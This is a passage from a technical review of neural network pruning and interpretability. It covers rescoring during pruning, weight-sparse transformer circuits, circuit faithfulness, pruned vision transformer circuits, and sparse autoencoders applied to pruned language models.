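Because of self-repair, importance scores can become outdated during pruning. In the opening example, a pruner who trusts the original scores removes the opposing neuron first, since its score is −1. This raises the core neuron's value to 4, twice its original score. If the pruner removes the core neuron first, the opposing neuron's value changes from −1 to +1, and deleting it based on its old score lowers the margin from 1 to 0. Pruning a few neurons at a time and recalculating the scores would detect both changes.

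Gong and colleagues show that scores from an intact network can be poor at identifying backup heads. They used several methods to rank the 141 heads that remain in GPT-2 small after removing the three name movers. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random one of the eight known backups above a random other head, so guessing gives 50%. Ablating each head in the intact model scored 60%, and the best of the other methods that used only the intact model scored 67%. Measuring each head's effect after removing the name movers scored 76%. Their own method, which measures how much each head's effect grows when the name movers are removed, scored 94%.

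The improvement from 60% to 76% is probably the one that matters for pruning. A pruner needs to know how important a head is now, which ordinary rescoring measures. The growth in a head's importance is more useful for finding backups. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, their method no longer found the backups (40%), so its success depended on which heads were removed.

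The study didn't prune a model in stages, so it is an inference that self-repair is a reason to rescore neurons after each pruning step. Direct evidence for rescoring is modest. Pochinkov and Schoots found that it helped only slightly, and Lim and colleagues found that accounting for interactions between neurons didn't improve accuracy. Rescoring may matter more when a model must keep one narrow ability that depends on a few components and their backups.

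Rescoring between rounds is often fast enough to try. Ten rounds would take at most two and a half hours at the speed of Eswar and colleagues' scoring. The amount removed in each round matters, because rescoring can't help if a main component and its backup both score low and are removed in the same round.

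## Whether pruned networks are easier to interpret

Pruning an ordinary network after training seems to make it little or no easier to understand, at least in the image classifiers where researchers have measured this carefully. The best evidence that having fewer connections to trace makes a network easier to understand comes from language models that researchers trained with most weights at zero from the start.

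### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, until the sparsest models had about one in 1,000 left. Weights set to zero still received updates, so they could become nonzero again later in training.

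The researchers then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Their search works as follows:

1. Give every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an entry of the vectors inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream.
2. Hold every switched-off node at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation).
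3. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. A switch has no useful gradient of its own, so a smooth curve stands in for it.
4. Find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Then count its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

The circuits of a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. The circuit for closing a quotation with the matching mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to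 the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. Ablating only the nodes in the circuits severely damaged performance, so the model needs them.

Another circuit led to a successful prediction about the whole model. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over earlier tokens. A very long list should dilute this average and cause errors, and the unpruned model failed to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

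The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. The researchers also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

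### Small circuits that the model may not use

Comparing circuits by their number of edges favours sparse models, because a dense model has a nonzero weight between almost any two nodes that could be connected. Its circuits therefore have many edges even when they have few nodes. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on three language tasks and counted nodes instead. On two of the tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

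Drori also found that the search can produce circuits that the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. Drori then tried sentences in which both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits from 77 successful searches were almost always wrong, because they relied on a shortcut that the model could not have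 been using.

Rescaling explains part of the problem. As in self-repair, it amplifies what remains after a removal, so a few nodes can have the effect that many had before. When Drori kept the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

These results count against the search method more than against sparse training. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, but suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones. The researchers tested the bracket prediction on the whole model, so it is stronger evidence for sparse training than the edge count is.

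### Pruning a vision transformer after training

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether ordinary pruning also produces simpler circuits. The main model was DeiT-III, an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, chosen mostly by Wanda score, and then finetuned the pruned model to recover accuracy. He trained some versions on the correct labels and others to imitate the original model's predictions (distillation).

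Zhang cites two earlier studies, including Frankle and Bau's *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), as finding that single units in pruned image classifiers were no easier to interpret than those in unpruned ones. Zhang also examined single neurons, but concentrated on the circuits behind whole decisions.

Recovery finetuning makes such comparisons difficult because it changes a network even without pruning. Zhang therefore also finetuned the original model without removing any weights. Each neuron in the last block received a score from 0.5 (chance) to 1 for how well it separated one class of picture from the others. The average score was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 after finetuning alone, and 0.791 after pruning 70% of the weights and finetuning, so finetuning explains the whole drop and pruning offset some of it. In an older model, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score further,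 so its effect on single neurons may depend on the model.

The weights became more modular after pruning, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. To measure this, Zhang used an algorithm to divide each feed-forward layer into 12 groups, then added up the share of each group's connection strength that led outside it. The modularity gap is this sum for randomly shuffled weights minus the sum for the real ones. It rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 at a pruning ratio of 70% and 1.03 at 90%. Finetuning alone left it at 0.27. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% was 0.33, so most of the increase comes from which weights were removed.

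### Circuits of equal fidelity

Zhang defines a class circuit as a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether pictures belong to one class when all other nodes are held at their averages. Zhang searched for these circuits much as Gao and colleagues did, but changed the method to avoid problems like those Drori found. The circuits had to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and Zhang prevented the rescaling steps from amplifying the remaining nodes. A test showed that circuits fitted to labels could learn to assign pictures of an unrelated class to the target class with 92.9% accuracy, although the model follows no such rule.

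A circuit can also be small because it is a poor copy of its model. Zhang measured its fidelity with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which the circuit and the model agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose the model assigns 10 of 100 pictures to a class and the circuit assigns none. They agree on 90%, but $p_e$ is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

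For each class, Zhang found the circuit with the lowest kappa among the models and trimmed the other circuits to the smallest size that still reached this level. For American alligators, the lowest value was 0.68. The original model's circuit had a kappa of 0.72, so Zhang could trim it from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%. The average results for 100 classes were:

| Model | Circuit size, share of nodes | Difference from original, points | Classes with a smaller circuit |
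|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | – | – |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 15.6% | +0.57 | 30 |
| 70% pruned, trained on labels | 15.8% | +0.75 | 31 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 15.9% | +0.84 | 35 |
| 90% pruned, trained on labels | 15.8% | +0.72 | 32 |

In a separate comparison, finetuning alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points, and pruning 70% of the weights added another 0.58. Relative to their size, the circuits of different classes shared at least as many nodes as before. The circuits had fewer weights after pruning, about a third of the original number at 70% pruning and a ninth at 90%, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. They used a slightly larger share of the weights that remained.

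There is stronger evidence that pruning does not shrink a model's circuits than that it enlarges them. Pruned models tolerate mean ablation poorly, which could make their circuits appear larger. Replacing a random 10% of nodes with their averages left the original model with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models with about half, and the 90%-pruned models with almost none. When Zhang instead replaced removed nodes with their activations on other pictures, circuits in the distilled 90%-pruned model were no longer clearly larger, but those in the 70%-pruned model still were.

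Details of the search can also affect the results more than pruning does. Presenting all the pictures of the target class first, instead of mixing them with the others, increased one measured difference from 1.5 points to 6.1. Zhang found no clear reduction in size with any of the alternatives tested, although some estimates suggested one when rescaling was not limited.

The same fragility can make a pruned model's explanations look better. An attribution map ranks pixels by how much they influenced the prediction, and a common test is to delete the top-ranked pixels first and measure how quickly the model loses confidence. Pruned models lost confidence faster, which would normally mean a better map, but they also did so when Zhang deleted pixels at random. The map's advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 to 0.14 at 70% pruning and 0.01 at 90%.

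All these circuits are also far too large for a person to understand. A circuit with 15 per cent of the model's 74,160 nodes has about 11,000 nodes, while the circuit for the quotation task has 12. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a circuit of 11,000 nodes would still be too large to understand if it were a few per cent smaller.

Zhang suggests that pruning and sparse training give different results because of when the network becomes sparse. A network that trains with few weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation that developed using all of them. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this. Zhang also cites a method that rewrites a trained language model's weights as sparse factors and finds smaller circuits, so ordinary training may not rule out such circuits. That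 method creates new units, whereas pruning keeps the original ones.

### Restoring a class's missing weights

Zhang also used pruning to check whether the circuits contain what each class depends on. For this test, Zhang removed 70% of the weights in one step, without finetuning, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. For each class, Zhang then restored pruned weights that connected two nodes in the circuit found for that class in the original model, and measured how much of the drop in the class's log-probability this reversed.

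Restoring the pruned weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage from Wanda pruning across 100 classes, and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. The restored weights were about 4% of those in the model's blocks. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights in the alligator circuit.

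The damage Wanda pruning does to a class is concentrated in that class's own circuit. Zhang undid 94% of the damage by restoring weights inside the circuit, but only 8% by restoring an equal number of weights outside it. Zhang matched the two sets by layer and importance score to rule out the possibility that the difference arose only because circuits contain more high-scoring weights.

An ordinary importance score can find part of this damage without a circuit. Restoring the weights chosen by a Wanda score calculated on pictures of the class undid 65% of the damage. It is important to check other classes too, because restoring the weights picked by some gradient-based scores made the model assign nearly every picture to the class. Restoring a class's own circuit raised these false assignments by only 0.1 points.

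This test is good evidence that the circuits correspond to something the model uses, which their small size alone doesn't show. But it doesn't show how the model recognises an alligator. The study is a preprint that covers two related image classifiers, and Zhang did not run the restoration test on models that had recovered through finetuning.

### Sparse autoencoders on pruned models

Researchers also study networks through features, which can be easier to interpret than neurons because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, a residual stream vector $x$, after standardisation, becomes

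$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the 64 largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero. Each remaining entry measures how strongly one feature is present, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives that feature's direction in the stream. Training minimizes the difference between the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and $x$.

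Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B without retraining them. They then trained a separate autoencoder on activations from a middle layer of each original and each pruned model. They counted a feature from the original model's autoencoder as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model's autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

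They then sorted the original features into five equal groups by how often they were active. Features in the rarest group survived much more often than those in the most frequent group:

| Model | Pruning | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
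| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, the rank correlation between feature frequency and survival was −1.0, meaning that survival fell at each of the four steps from the rarest group to the most frequent. The relationship is weaker than that figure suggests, because each correlation covers only five group averages. A random ordering of five groups would produce a perfect correlation, positive or negative, 1.7% of the time. The relationship is much looser for single features, where a model that predicted survival from frequency and pruning ratio was right 69.5% of the time.

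Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to damage frequent features because they depend on weights that many features share. But rare features may seem to survive better partly because of how the researchers trained the autoencoders. When they trained two on the same model from different random starting points, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. The match between original and pruned models was often above 50%, apparently because both autoencoders had the same starting point. Training may change a rare feature less because it is active on few tokens, so its direction could stay close to its starting value in both autoencoders and seem to survive, whatever pruning did to the model. Repeating the comparison with different starting points would test this.

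The share of features that survived pruning also did not track how well the model worked. At a pruning ratio of 30%, 67% of Gemma 3's features survived Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning, but perplexity rose from 64 to 822 after Wanda and to 333 after magnitude pruning.

The researchers also tested whether surviving features had more influence on the model's predictions. They removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next token changed. The average change in the original Gemma 3 was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. In the other models, the two groups differed by at most 1.2%.

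Borobia and colleagues conclude that whether a feature survives pruning does not predict its causal importance, but their test could easily have missed a difference. As they describe it, whenever they removed a feature, they also replaced the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which left out about 37% of the variance in Gemma 3. This loss was the same for features that survived pruning and those that didn't, and it probably caused most of the measured change. Only 64 of 9,216 features are active on any one token, so removing a single feature would usually have no effect on a given token. Subtracting the effect of the reconstruction alone would give a fairer comparison.

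A network's own neurons can also serve as features. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Comparing the same neurons before and after pruning would avoid having to match two separately trained dictionaries.

### Reusing an autoencoder after pruning

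Training a new autoencoder for every pruned model takes a lot of compute, so reusing the original model's autoencoder would be useful. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, an August 2026 preprint, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili pruned four models and tested the original models' autoencoders on the pruned versions. Their main tests used Gemma-2-2B, which has a published autoencoder for each of its 26 layers.

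They measured how little the model's predictions changed when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the stream, with 1 meaning no change. They also tested interventions that remove ten features at a time. One tries to break an unwanted link, such as a link between gender and profession, and another tries to affect one concept without disturbing others. At a pruning ratio of 50%, the averages for layers 9 to 17 were:

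| Measure (higher is better) | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Breaking an unwanted link | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Affecting only one concept | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The top row suggests that the autoencoder still works well after magnitude pruning, but the interventions lost 57% and 79% of their effect. Even after Wanda, which left the top row unchanged, they lost 21% and 28%. Anyone who reuses an autoencoder on a pruned model should therefore repeat the interventions they plan to rely on. The scores don't show whether the autoencoder no longer fits the activations or the pruned model now represents these concepts differently.

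Gupte and colleagues explain the differences between pruning methods by the average squared change in a layer's output, which they call the perturbation energy. SparseGPT is designed to minimise this quantity, while Wanda and magnitude pruning approximate it more crudely, so in theory SparseGPT should do the least damage. Magnitude pruning usually did the most damage, but on Gemma-2-2B, Wanda beat SparseGPT on eight of nine measures averaged over all layers. The theory only sets an upper limit on the reconstruction error, so it can't guarantee a ranking of the methods.

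It also doesn't explain why the middle layers suffered most, averaged over all methods and measures, even though their own perturbation energy was the lowest. The researchers suspect that damage builds up from earlier layers. They tried pruning early layers less and later layers more while keeping the average at 50%. With Wanda, this lowered the model's perplexity from 212 to 148, but they did not report whether the autoencoders worked better.

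### Uneven damage behind stable averages

Average accuracy can hide damage in the same way. Hooker, Courville and colleagues raised this problem for image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Zhang cites it among several studies that found pruning harms some classes, groups and unusual examples much more than others. Later studies linked these differences to how uncertain the original model was about a class and how close that class's images were to the boundary between classes.

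Such differences are easy to confuse with noise. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models for each setting to separate real effects from chance. Zhang instead split each class's images in half and checked whether both halves showed similar losses. The correlation between halves was 0.70 at a pruning ratio of 90% and 0.49 at 70%, so the differences between classes were mostly real at 90% but much less certain at 70%. At 90%, Wanda and magnitude pruning also harmed largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

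Wanda pruning at 70% followed by finetuning gave an average accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 81.6% for finetuning alone. Accuracy on individual classes changed much more, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, but finetuning without pruning caused almost as much variation, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Comparing the pruned model only with the original would have mistakenly attributed the effects of both pruning and finetuning to pruning.

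Classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy at 90% pruning. The rank correlation was between about 0.4 and 0.5, and part of it remained after Zhang accounted for six other factors, including the model's accuracy on the class before pruning. But circuit size clearly improved on those factors in predicting accuracy loss for new classes only with magnitude pruning. With Wanda, finding out which classes pruning has damaged still requires testing each class separately.
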